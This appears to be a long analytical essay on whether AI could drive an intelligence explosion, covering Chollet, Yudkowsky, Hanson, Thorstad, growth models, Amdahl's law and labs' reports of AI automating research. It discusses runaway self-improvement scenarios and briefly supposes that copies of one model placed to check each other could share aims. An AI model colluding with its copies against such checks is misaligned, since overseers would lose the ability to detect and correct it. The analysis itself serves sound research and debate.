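François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras neural-network library, argued in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence is a product of culture and groups. He wrote that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He also argued that children who grow up outside human society cannot later acquire language, and that people with extremely high IQs do not gain power or solve great problems in proportion to their scores. He compared improving a brain by itself to speeding up a factory's conveyor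 belt and expecting the whole line to produce more.

Chollet thinks civilisation as a whole builds AI. The economist Robin Hanson holds a similar view, that innovation comes from many small contributions across an economy. Civilisation already improves itself, since people use books, computers and software to make better ones, and Chollet thought this loop had brought only linear progress. In his view, an AI more intelligent than any person would join the loop as one more contributor. Like a human, it could not design its own superior alone. In an interview that AI Podcast Clips released as *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said it usually doesn't end in an explosion, because when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

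Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers the essay almost line by line. He argues that Chollet's reasons for calling an explosion impossible fail, but he does not try to prove that one will happen.

One of those reasons is the claim that general intelligence doesn't exist, though the rest of the argument does not depend on it. Chollet based this claim on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that in our world, unlike in an average of all possible worlds, past patterns tend to continue, and some methods exploit this more widely than others.

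He illustrated the point with a coin. If someone has seen it land heads M times and tails N times, and knows nothing else about it, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That gives 1/2 before any flips, and 151/227, or about 67 per cent, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always gives 73 per cent works well for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well on the same coin, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. It doesn't detect patterns in the order of the flips, such as strict alternation, which a person would notice. So one method can be more general than another even though none is best at everything. Similarly, humans can be more generally intelligent than octopuses, as walking on the Moon suggests, even though octopuses are better suited to an octopus's life.

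### What a mind needs from its surroundings

Yudkowsky accepted that human brains need human company to develop, but he denied that this shows how much of intelligence is stored outside them, since the visual cortex also needs light to develop properly. There was no selection pressure for brains to develop without light or company, because ancestral children always had both. Engineers might still build a brain that does, just as they build cars although no animal has wheels for limbs.

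Yudkowsky thought it equally weak to argue from the limits of gifted people. Humans share nearly all their brain design, so the mathematician John von Neumann was only slightly different from his neighbours. The cleverest chimpanzee cannot build a rocket, but this doesn't show that no human can. The comparison counts against Chollet's inference, but it also supports Chollet's starting point, because people 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as rocket engineers and built no rockets. A better brain made cumulative culture possible, but building rockets also took thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. If so, an AI's abilities on its first day would matter less than how fast it could accumulate knowledge.

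Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the board game Go. Human players learn from masters and a large stock of recorded games, and nobody who had to reinvent the game alone could beat a professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo also began with records of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and reached a level far above any human's after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general machine couldn't surpass what people know about reasoning or scientific research in the same way.

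AlphaGo Zero refutes the claim that a mind can never outgrow the culture around it, but it is less clear how far the example extends. The program could play millions of games against itself because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, with very little computation, and can tell who has won. Nobody can simulate a drug trial or a chip factory that well. The program also depended on the culture of DeepMind's engineers, who supplied its learning method and hardware, even though it did without the culture of Go players.

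Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He wrote that a mind needs some experience of a problem, but not necessarily a lot, and that getting it might take three days instead of thirty years. That is correct, but the fact that a machine learned Go in three days doesn't show that other subjects need little experience. Researchers can only find out field by field how much experience a machine needs, and how much of it a simulation or a library can provide.

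### One mind or a hundred

The argument's conclusion is about "one mind", but Yudkowsky did not see what the word "individual" added. He said that if a hundred agents act coherently towards a goal, it matters little from outside whether we call them a hundred agents or a single agency. The explosion could equally come from a well-coordinated group of machines.

Critics often accuse AI researchers of ignoring groups. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) helps show where the accusation is fair by distinguishing two forms of individualism in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Ontological individualism treats intelligence as a property of single people or systems. Methodological individualism means testing agents by themselves rather than among other agents. Most AI benchmarks are individualist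 in both ways, since they give one model a series of tasks to do alone.

Nick Bostrom, however, whose *Superintelligence* is the main target of many social critics, rejects ontological individualism. As Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note, he counts firms, gossip networks, academic communities and humankind as possible bearers of intelligence, and he compares machines with humanity's combined intellectual capability as well as with single people. The charge of individualism therefore fits the people who build and measure AI better than it fits the best-known theorists of the intelligence explosion. Individualism in measurement still matters, because researchers tend to build what they measure. *Unsocial Intelligence* treats the choice between building AI to rival an isolated person and building it to rival a society as a question of values, since the two aims would probably lead to very different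 systems.

Yudkowsky also doubted that human groups are as powerful as Chollet supposed. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won a single game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum with four chess masters to guide them. Yudkowsky concluded that a thousand brains do far less than a thousand times the work of one, probably because speech is a slow way to connect them. But the crowd chose its moves by vote, which is a poor way to organise research, and Kasparov had learned from generations of players and trainers. The game shows that adding people to a vote achieves little, but not what a laboratory or a chip company can do with specialists and managers.

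Groups of machines would also become harder to coordinate as they grow. A group of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might need to communicate, and a group of 1,000 has 499,500. Human organisations reduce this number with departments and chains of command. AI agents could exchange information much faster than people, and one could copy what another has learned without years of schooling, but they would still need a way to decide which agents should communicate and whose results to trust.

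Chollet had also written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which Yudkowsky found startling. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who think 1,000 times faster but can't run new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that AI progress might speed up only fiftyfold. In the simplest model, where everything except thinking takes as long as before, a fiftyfold gain requires thinking to fill about 98 per cent of research time now. The true share could be lower, because he expected the fast researchers to switch to smaller experiments. His guess implies that the researchers' surroundings would limit the speed-up in progress to 5 per cent of the speed-up in thinking. That is still as large as the speed-up that *AI 2027* gives to its best AI researchers.

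Chollet's argument doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but part of it holds. A machine that outperforms every individual researcher has not yet outperformed the whole system of researchers, tools and factories that produces AI, and it would need to do so to continue AI development alone. Better thinking also doesn't speed up everything that research depends on. Yudkowsky is right that recursive systems do not always progress linearly, and he cites the exponential growth of world output. But whole economies produce that growth, so it is evidence that a civilisation can compound its gains, not that one of its members can.

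Chollet has since moved to a more radical position, according to Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter. It lists him among those who suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Such returns would lower the exponent p in the loop's equation, whether the intelligence belongs to one mind or many.

### Intelligence and techne

Some of the confusion arises because "intelligence" can mean what a brain does or what a person with a library and a laboratory does. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, use the word only for an individual's cognitive capacity, and use "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technological artefacts. Human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, but human techne has improved considerably. Burke and Wills were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha but had much less techne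 at Cooper Creek.

Jebari and Lundborg add that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They infer that if machine techne surpassed human techne, the transition would probably be prolonged rather than explosive, and human organisations could control the machines. A machine would first overtake people with poor tools and little support, and the best-equipped only much later.

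The time a machine takes to get from the level of the worst-equipped people to that of the best-equipped depends on how its ability grows. Suppose that its techne, I, follows the equation dI/dt = k·I^p, with k and the starting level both equal to 1, and that the best-equipped people have 1,000 times the techne of the worst-equipped. If p = 1, the machine doubles its techne in 0.69 units of time and multiplies it by 1,000 in 6.9, so the thousandfold range takes ten times as long to cross as a twofold one. If p = 2, the times are 0.5 and 0.999 units, and the wider range takes only about twice as long. Wide variation among people therefore prolongs the transition a lot if growth is steady but much less if the feedback loop is already explosive, so it can't be the reason for believing that the loop won't explode.

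The distinction is more useful than this inference. An AI research organisation's chips, data, engineers and suppliers all count towards its techne, which makes it harder to picture the loop as happening inside a single mind.

### Large models as cultural technologies

A language model consists largely of patterns in what people have written, so culture is part of the model as well as its surroundings. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans built on this idea in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. They argue that it is a mistake to see large models primarily as intelligent agents. They see a large model as a new means for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and group it with writing, print and internet search. Shalizi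 also holds that the singularity has already happened.

They also compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, which condense more information than any participant has. In an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it, although few of them know which mine closed. Prices and official categories leave out nearly everything about the mines and people they summarize. A language model also loses information when it condenses a vast body of writing, and people can then query the model and recombine what it holds.

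The view that intelligence is a product of culture explains a good deal about models that have only learned to predict text. Such a model can write competently about tax law because many people have written about it. The explanation is less complete for models that developers then train by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out solutions and receives a reward for correct ones. Some of what a model learns this way is not in anything people have written. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and found strategies that were not in human games.

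A social technology can still act. Firms and states are social technologies, and they make plans, sign contracts and fight wars. A model that can do AI research is a cultural technology that helps to make the next one, which is all Good's loop needs. Farrell and his co-authors describe well where the abilities of large models come from, but their description doesn't settle how far those abilities can grow.

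### A plural explosion

Evans later applied the social view to the explosion itself in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). The three, who work in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research group, say the picture of a single vast mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They expect an explosion that is "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with humanity.

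They argue from history that intelligence has leapt forward several times before, each time through a new kind of group rather than a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people pass on knowledge, so each generation could start where the last one stopped. Writing, law and bureaucracy then produced institutions that could do more than their members understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and in this sense the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

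On this account, AI continues the series. People already direct teams of AI agents, and an agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give parts of the problem to the copies and combine their answers. A copy that gets stuck can start a smaller team. Evans and colleagues foresee eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, in a system that grows like a city. They think the people who design such systems should borrow from courts and markets, where roles such as judge and attorney stay the same whoever fills them.

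This view places the intelligence explosion in a society of machines and people rather than in a single machine, but it doesn't deny that one is coming. On this view, the explosion in a real sense "is already here", and intelligence will become radically more powerful. The equation for the loop works equally well if *I* measures the ability of a society of agents. The exponent could be higher, because more agents can divide the work more finely. *AI 2027* already describes an explosion involving many agents.

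The remaining disagreement is about speed and control. Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for changes such as the spread of language and writing, which took thousands of years, but the term usually means something far faster. Agreeing that AI belongs in a series with writing doesn't settle whether the next step will take a century or a few months, and their essay doesn't estimate how fast it will happen.

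They warn that fear of a "monolithic singularity" leads to policies against a technology that may never exist. If power is spread over many agents with different tasks, some can check the others, as branches of government do. This is a reasonable hope, but the agents must differ in more than their tasks. A judge can check a prosecutor partly because they are separate people with separate careers. If copies of one model fill both roles, they may share the same blind spots and aims, and Yudkowsky's point about a hundred agents applies again.

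### The society-of-thought experiment

Evans and colleagues rely on a study that two of them co-wrote. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and proposes that they do better because the chain resembles an argument among several people, not merely because it is longer.

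The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without reasoning training. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four kinds of conversational behaviour in each chain of reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. Controlling for the problem and the length of the chain, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to ask and answer its own questions, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences from its non-reasoning counterpart were 45.9 and 37.8 points. Model size did not explain the gap, since even the largest model without reasoning training wrote mostly in monologue.

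These figures are correlations, so Kim and colleagues also tested for a causal effect. They searched the internal activity of a small model, with 8 billion parameters and trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, for features linked to conversation. They chose one that becomes active at words such as "Oh!", where a speaker expresses surprise or realises something. They amplified this feature while the model played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

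Over 1,024 puzzles, amplifying the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. Amplification also made all four conversational behaviours more common. Randomly chosen conversational features also helped, but only by about 4 percentage points more than random features of other kinds, so most of the large gain is specific to this feature.

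Kim and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown puzzles. The reward was 90 per cent for correct answers and 10 per cent for correct formatting, with none for conversation. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and the model began to question itself and contradict its earlier ideas. Other copies were first trained on examples written either as dialogues among several characters or as monologues, using the same problems and correct answers. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the copies trained on dialogues solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 28 per cent for those trained on monologues. In a second model family, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps. In the first family, however, the model trained without examples eventually caught up.

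The experiments show that something about back-and-forth reasoning helps small models solve puzzles, but they are weaker evidence that the reasoning is social. Amplifying the "Oh!" feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle and backtrack more often. All of this could also describe a single reasoner who notices mistakes. The AI judge agreed well with human raters about how often the behaviours occurred, but when Kim and colleagues tested it on real debates with the speakers' names removed, it assigned words to the right speaker 82 per cent of the time with two speakers and 69 per cent with four. A model's chain of reasoning has no real speakers to check the judge's answers against. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the chains are conversations among simulated people or one mind's simulation of such conversations.

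Evans and colleagues make a stronger claim, that conversational structure "causally accounts" for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. But the interventions used small models on number puzzles, plus a test with fabricated political headlines, while the evidence about DeepSeek-R1 on hard problems is statistical. Both large models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may reason differently.

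Even if the social reading is entirely correct, it gives little reason to expect that the need for groups will slow AI down. Human societies took thousands of years to develop debate and the division of labour, but a small model developed something resembling debate in 250 training steps, with a reward for right answers and no surrounding institutions. Reinforcement learning also taught the model to solve puzzles that it could rarely solve after training on human text, which is more than one would expect from a technology that only passes on what people have written.

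### Forecasting as a test

The social view of intelligence also leads to a testable prediction. If human ability lies in tools, training and teamwork, a well-equipped team should be much harder to beat than an unaided person. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually, draw this conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people without technology, although the two hardly differ biologically, and that AI will raise human ability further.

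In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The prediction applies particularly to teams, and especially to teams with simple automated tools. They chose these tasks because they think much of the error in them is irreducible and trained people are already close to the minimum. In chess, by contrast, they say speed of calculation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

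A common way to score forecasts shows what irreducible error means. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. A perfect forecaster can beat an imperfect one by very little. When the true chance is 70 per cent, for example, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average and one who says 60 per cent scores 0.22.

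But the minimum depends on what the forecaster knows. If better research could sort these events into two equal groups, with chances of 90 and 50 per cent, the lowest possible average score would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, in a guide to their essay for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that irreducible error falls as data such as polls improve. They still expect trained teams with fairly simple tools to forecast nearly as well as the data allow.

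Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had found this the hardest of their predictions to refute, and he reviewed the evidence in mid-2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The forecasting site Metaculus scores humans and machines on a common scale. Alexander extended its trend line for general-purpose models to July 2026, added an allowance for software that guides a model through a long research process, and estimated that the best AI forecasters scored about 31 points, against 36 for the top professionals. With AI gaining 0.9 points a month, the two would be level in about six months.

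Contests between people and machines test the prediction more directly. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, both answered about fifty questions of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, such as who would win an election in Nepal and whether the United States would attack Iran. Humans came first and second, and an AI from the company Preseen came third. The summer contest was still running when Alexander wrote. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a machine a 15 per cent chance of winning it, and a 95 per cent chance that one would win a cup before 2030.

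Fifty questions are too few to separate good forecasters. If every event had a true chance of 70 per cent and the outcomes were independent, someone who always said 60 per cent would beat someone who always said 70 per cent in about 22 per cent of fifty-question contests. Alexander reasonably called the best people and the best machines too close to tell apart, with people perhaps slightly ahead outside finance.

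The prediction does not cover the more dramatic reports. Preseen's program beat every human in a Metaculus tournament, but the questions were about financial markets, not geopolitical events. The founder of one company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Even if that is accurate, much of the profit could have come from speed, because a program can search hundreds of markets for mispriced bets while a person studies a few. Dan Schwarz, who heads the forecasting company FutureSearch, claims in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI is at least competitive with teams of people. He sells such a system, and AI could be competitive with teams without contradicting the prediction.

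By mid-2026 the prediction about forecasting had not been disproved, but it had not faced a hard test either, because AI had only just reached the human level. The outcome depends on whether machines stop near that level or pass it, and Alexander expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two. It also depends on what counts as a simple tool. Narayanan and Kapoor say that advances in AI may improve both sides of the comparison. A human team that can consult the AI it is competing against can copy its forecasts and never fall far behind, but in chess such teams do best by deferring to the machine. The prediction is therefore meaningful only if the human team cannot use that AI.

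### Persuasion and the self-interest condition

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

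Debate champions and professional canvassers are certainly trained humans, and a threefold difference is meaningful. But the result doesn't meet the prediction's terms, because giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this argument in their original essay, where they set aside an earlier study in which an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity of their own accord. The new result also doesn't show how AI would fare against a team with tools, which is the comparison they stress most.

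The study does weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, which was that trained people would be close to the best possible performance in persuasion. Professional canvassers turned out to be far from it, at least in fundraising. People may guard their vital interests more carefully than their spare cash, so that neither a person nor a machine could get far in persuading them to act against those interests. But researchers can't ethically test this by trying to talk volunteers into ruining themselves. Better evidence will probably have to come from records of fraud, where people hand over money they never meant to give away and human professionals have long experience.

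## Whether AI research can drive itself

A machine that could argue and forecast better than any person would still depend on people to make its chips and supply its electricity. On the simplest reading of Good's argument, the self-improvement loop would need nothing from society once it had started.

Economists who model the loop claim less than this. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power. Society would still have to supply labour, chips and electricity at current levels.

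### What a laboratory needs and what it decides

So far, AI laboratories have needed much more computing power and many more staff every year. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power that developers use to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Laboratories also need legal permission to build and run data centres, and they need data. Some researchers argue that most of the progress credited to better algorithms has come from better data.

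Outside investors pay for most of this in advance because they expect customers to pay later. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the risk. He said he couldn't buy a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year in 2027 on the assumption that growth would continue at tenfold a year, because the company would go bankrupt if growth were only fivefold or came a year late. If customers are slow to find uses for its models, a laboratory can therefore run short of money while the models are still improving.

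Other decisions happen inside the laboratory, where managers choose who gets computing time and what counts as progress. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company imposed extra security restrictions on work with Astra, its most capable model. In the following week, its reinforcement-learning work used 59 per cent less computing on Astra-class models. Researchers moved to other models, which made up about 85 per cent of the difference, so the restrictions changed which models the company improved, with little change in how much computing it used.

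### Hanson's case against a runaway project

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI could rapidly improve itself on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project, perhaps a small one, could build an AI able to rewrite its own code, and that this AI could go from below human ability to far above it before anyone else caught up. Hanson thought Yudkowsky misunderstood innovation. He argued that a capable system consists mostly of many small pieces of knowledge, which different firms discover, sell to one another and copy. He expected a project that kept to itself to fall behind, because it would have to reinvent everything the others shared.

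One of his test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose group at the Stanford Research Institute developed the computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his group to use its tools to build better tools, a self-improvement loop that included people. The tools eventually changed office work everywhere, but other firms made most of the money, and the group never got far ahead of the rest of the industry.

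Hanson also compared the earlier jumps in economic growth that came with farming and then industry. The pioneers gained each time, but others copied them, and he thought the pioneers' advantage had been smaller with industry than with farming. He calculated that if a third jump resembled the first two, the world economy might double in weeks or months instead of about fifteen years. It would still have prices, trade and many owners.

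Yudkowsky replied that AIs with different designs could not easily exchange parts of their minds, and that a project in the lead would have good reasons not to trade. He compared an AI's self-improvement to a nuclear pile. Nothing dramatic happens while each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one further fission, but the reaction runs away once that average is slightly above one.

The industry has not developed quite as either man imagined. Training a leading model costs far too much for a small isolated project, which supports Hanson's argument. But in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes an oligopoly forming around two or perhaps three laboratories that have access to the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Rivals also have less to copy when a laboratory uses its best model internally before selling it,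 as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Hanson's argument is strongest against the idea of a single winner. It doesn't show that the loop is weak across the industry, and Hanson thought growth could become extremely fast.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but questions whether they would then improve quickly for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth isn't enough. For example, a well-known 1960 extrapolation of population growth gave an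 infinite number of people by 2026.

His main reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Machines might do research better than people, but they too would have only the harder ideas left to find.

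Semiconductor chips kept improving at roughly the same pace throughout those 43 years because the industry added enough people and money to make up for the falling productivity. In Good's loop, machines would supply the extra effort, and Thorstad's examples don't show that the difficulty of further improvement would grow faster than the machines' contribution.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess and weather prediction, and he challenged his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential improvement. One candidate now is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, puts the doubling time at roughly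 four months, down from seven. That means task length grows about eightfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold, so on this measure performance has roughly kept up with the growth in computing power. The measure meets Thorstad's challenge but doesn't settle the dispute, because a system that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent.

### Amdahl's law and the work that remains

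Like Chollet, Thorstad expects bottlenecks to slow the loop. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, puts this objection in an exact form:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster (not the exponent in the growth equation), s is the speed-up of that part, and S is the speed-up of the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 80 days' worth of work 100 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8, the other 20 stay as they are, and the project takes 20.8 days. It is about 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 5 times faster.

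| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 95% | 16.8 |
| 99% | 50.3 |
| 100% | 100 |

People who expect an explosion can use the same table. Amdahl's law treats the automated share of the work as fixed, but laboratories are trying to raise it. Going from 80 to 90 per cent nearly doubles the overall speed, and automating the last 1 per cent also doubles it. A process that seems limited by its human steps can therefore speed up sharply as the last of them are automated.

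*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do. In the model, AI never masters every task, but an explosion can still happen if the human-only share shrinks fast enough. More output on one task can partly make up for less on another, and with the degree of substitution Tadepalli assumes, halving the human-only share raises the ceiling on research output almost sixfold. Anyone who argues that bottlenecks will prevent an explosion therefore has to explain why the remaining human tasks will stay hard to automate.

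Lambert says an intelligence explosion requires a loop that is closed, produces bigger improvements each time and doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a lower error doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. A leading model has to do many things well at once, and he thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together. When he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, people were excited about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models, but it never changed his job.

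He also sees diminishing returns to running more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four and sometimes benefits from 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents that run on similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Finally, research leaders have to divide a limited budget, and that will remain political however good the models become.

The argument about 300 tasks depends on a person assigning them. Lambert expects AI managers will soon have the same problem, but he gives less evidence for this. He also says the politics of resources "isn't a substantial friction", although it is the most clearly social item on his list. His best argument is about narrowness, because it explains why large gains on benchmarks might not make models better at building their successors.

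*Lossy self-improvement* doesn't quantify the loss, but *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) provides a way to represent it by treating the loop as a property of the whole research system. Only part of a gain in capability may survive the development process and raise research productivity, and it does so after a delay. The delay can slow an explosion, while a large enough loss prevents it.

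Organisations can also find ways around a bottleneck. Technologik gives the example of Indian drug makers, who avoided the bottlenecks of Western firms in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. They still needed years of trial and regulatory work before they changed the industry.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same steps, but Yudkowsky expected faster researchers to switch to smaller experiments. The value of extra thinking then depends on how well it can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, a shortage of one input matters less as the other becomes plentiful, but when σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

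Suppose AI multiplies the amount of thinking by 1,000 while computing power stays fixed. In a standard production function that gives the two equal weight, research output rises about 266-fold if σ is 2, about 32-fold if σ is 1, and only twofold if σ is 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at 2.58 from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the laboratories' ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. A strong shift towards computing suggests that it can replace labour.

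A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so laboratories need bigger experiments as their models grow. Whitfill and Wu then accounted for this by replacing raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, and estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking won't speed up research without more experiments.

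Whether software alone could cause an explosion depends largely on which of the two estimates is correct. If σ is below 1, an explosion with fixed computing power is possible only if new ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, and the laboratories don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went into experiments rather than final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio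 was constant, but if the true ratio changed over time, the error could badly distort the second estimate in particular.

Measuring judgement directly could provide better evidence. *TasteVal* (2026) defines an AI's research taste by the computing power it saves. The researchers recruited 24 experts from organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave people and models the same budgets for proposing experiments. If the experts need 20 hours on a graphics chip to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. If the multiplier kept rising as models improved, it would suggest thinking can replace a good deal of hardware.

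The need for hardware may be partly a result of how companies have directed research. Studies of algorithmic progress find that it has mostly benefited large models, which suggests that better algorithms will keep requiring more computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories have bought more hardware every year, so they have had little incentive to look for algorithms that work well without more hardware. If a laboratory's supply of chips stopped growing, it might look for such algorithms and make more progress than the historical record suggests.

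### What the laboratories have measured

Most measurements of AI doing AI research come from companies that sell AI, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

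Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. One test asks models to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average. In another project, AI agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

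Anthropic's evidence about judgement is less impressive than it first appears, because the models often improved on researchers' mistakes but were far from matching their good decisions. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour and had models suggest the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

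OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

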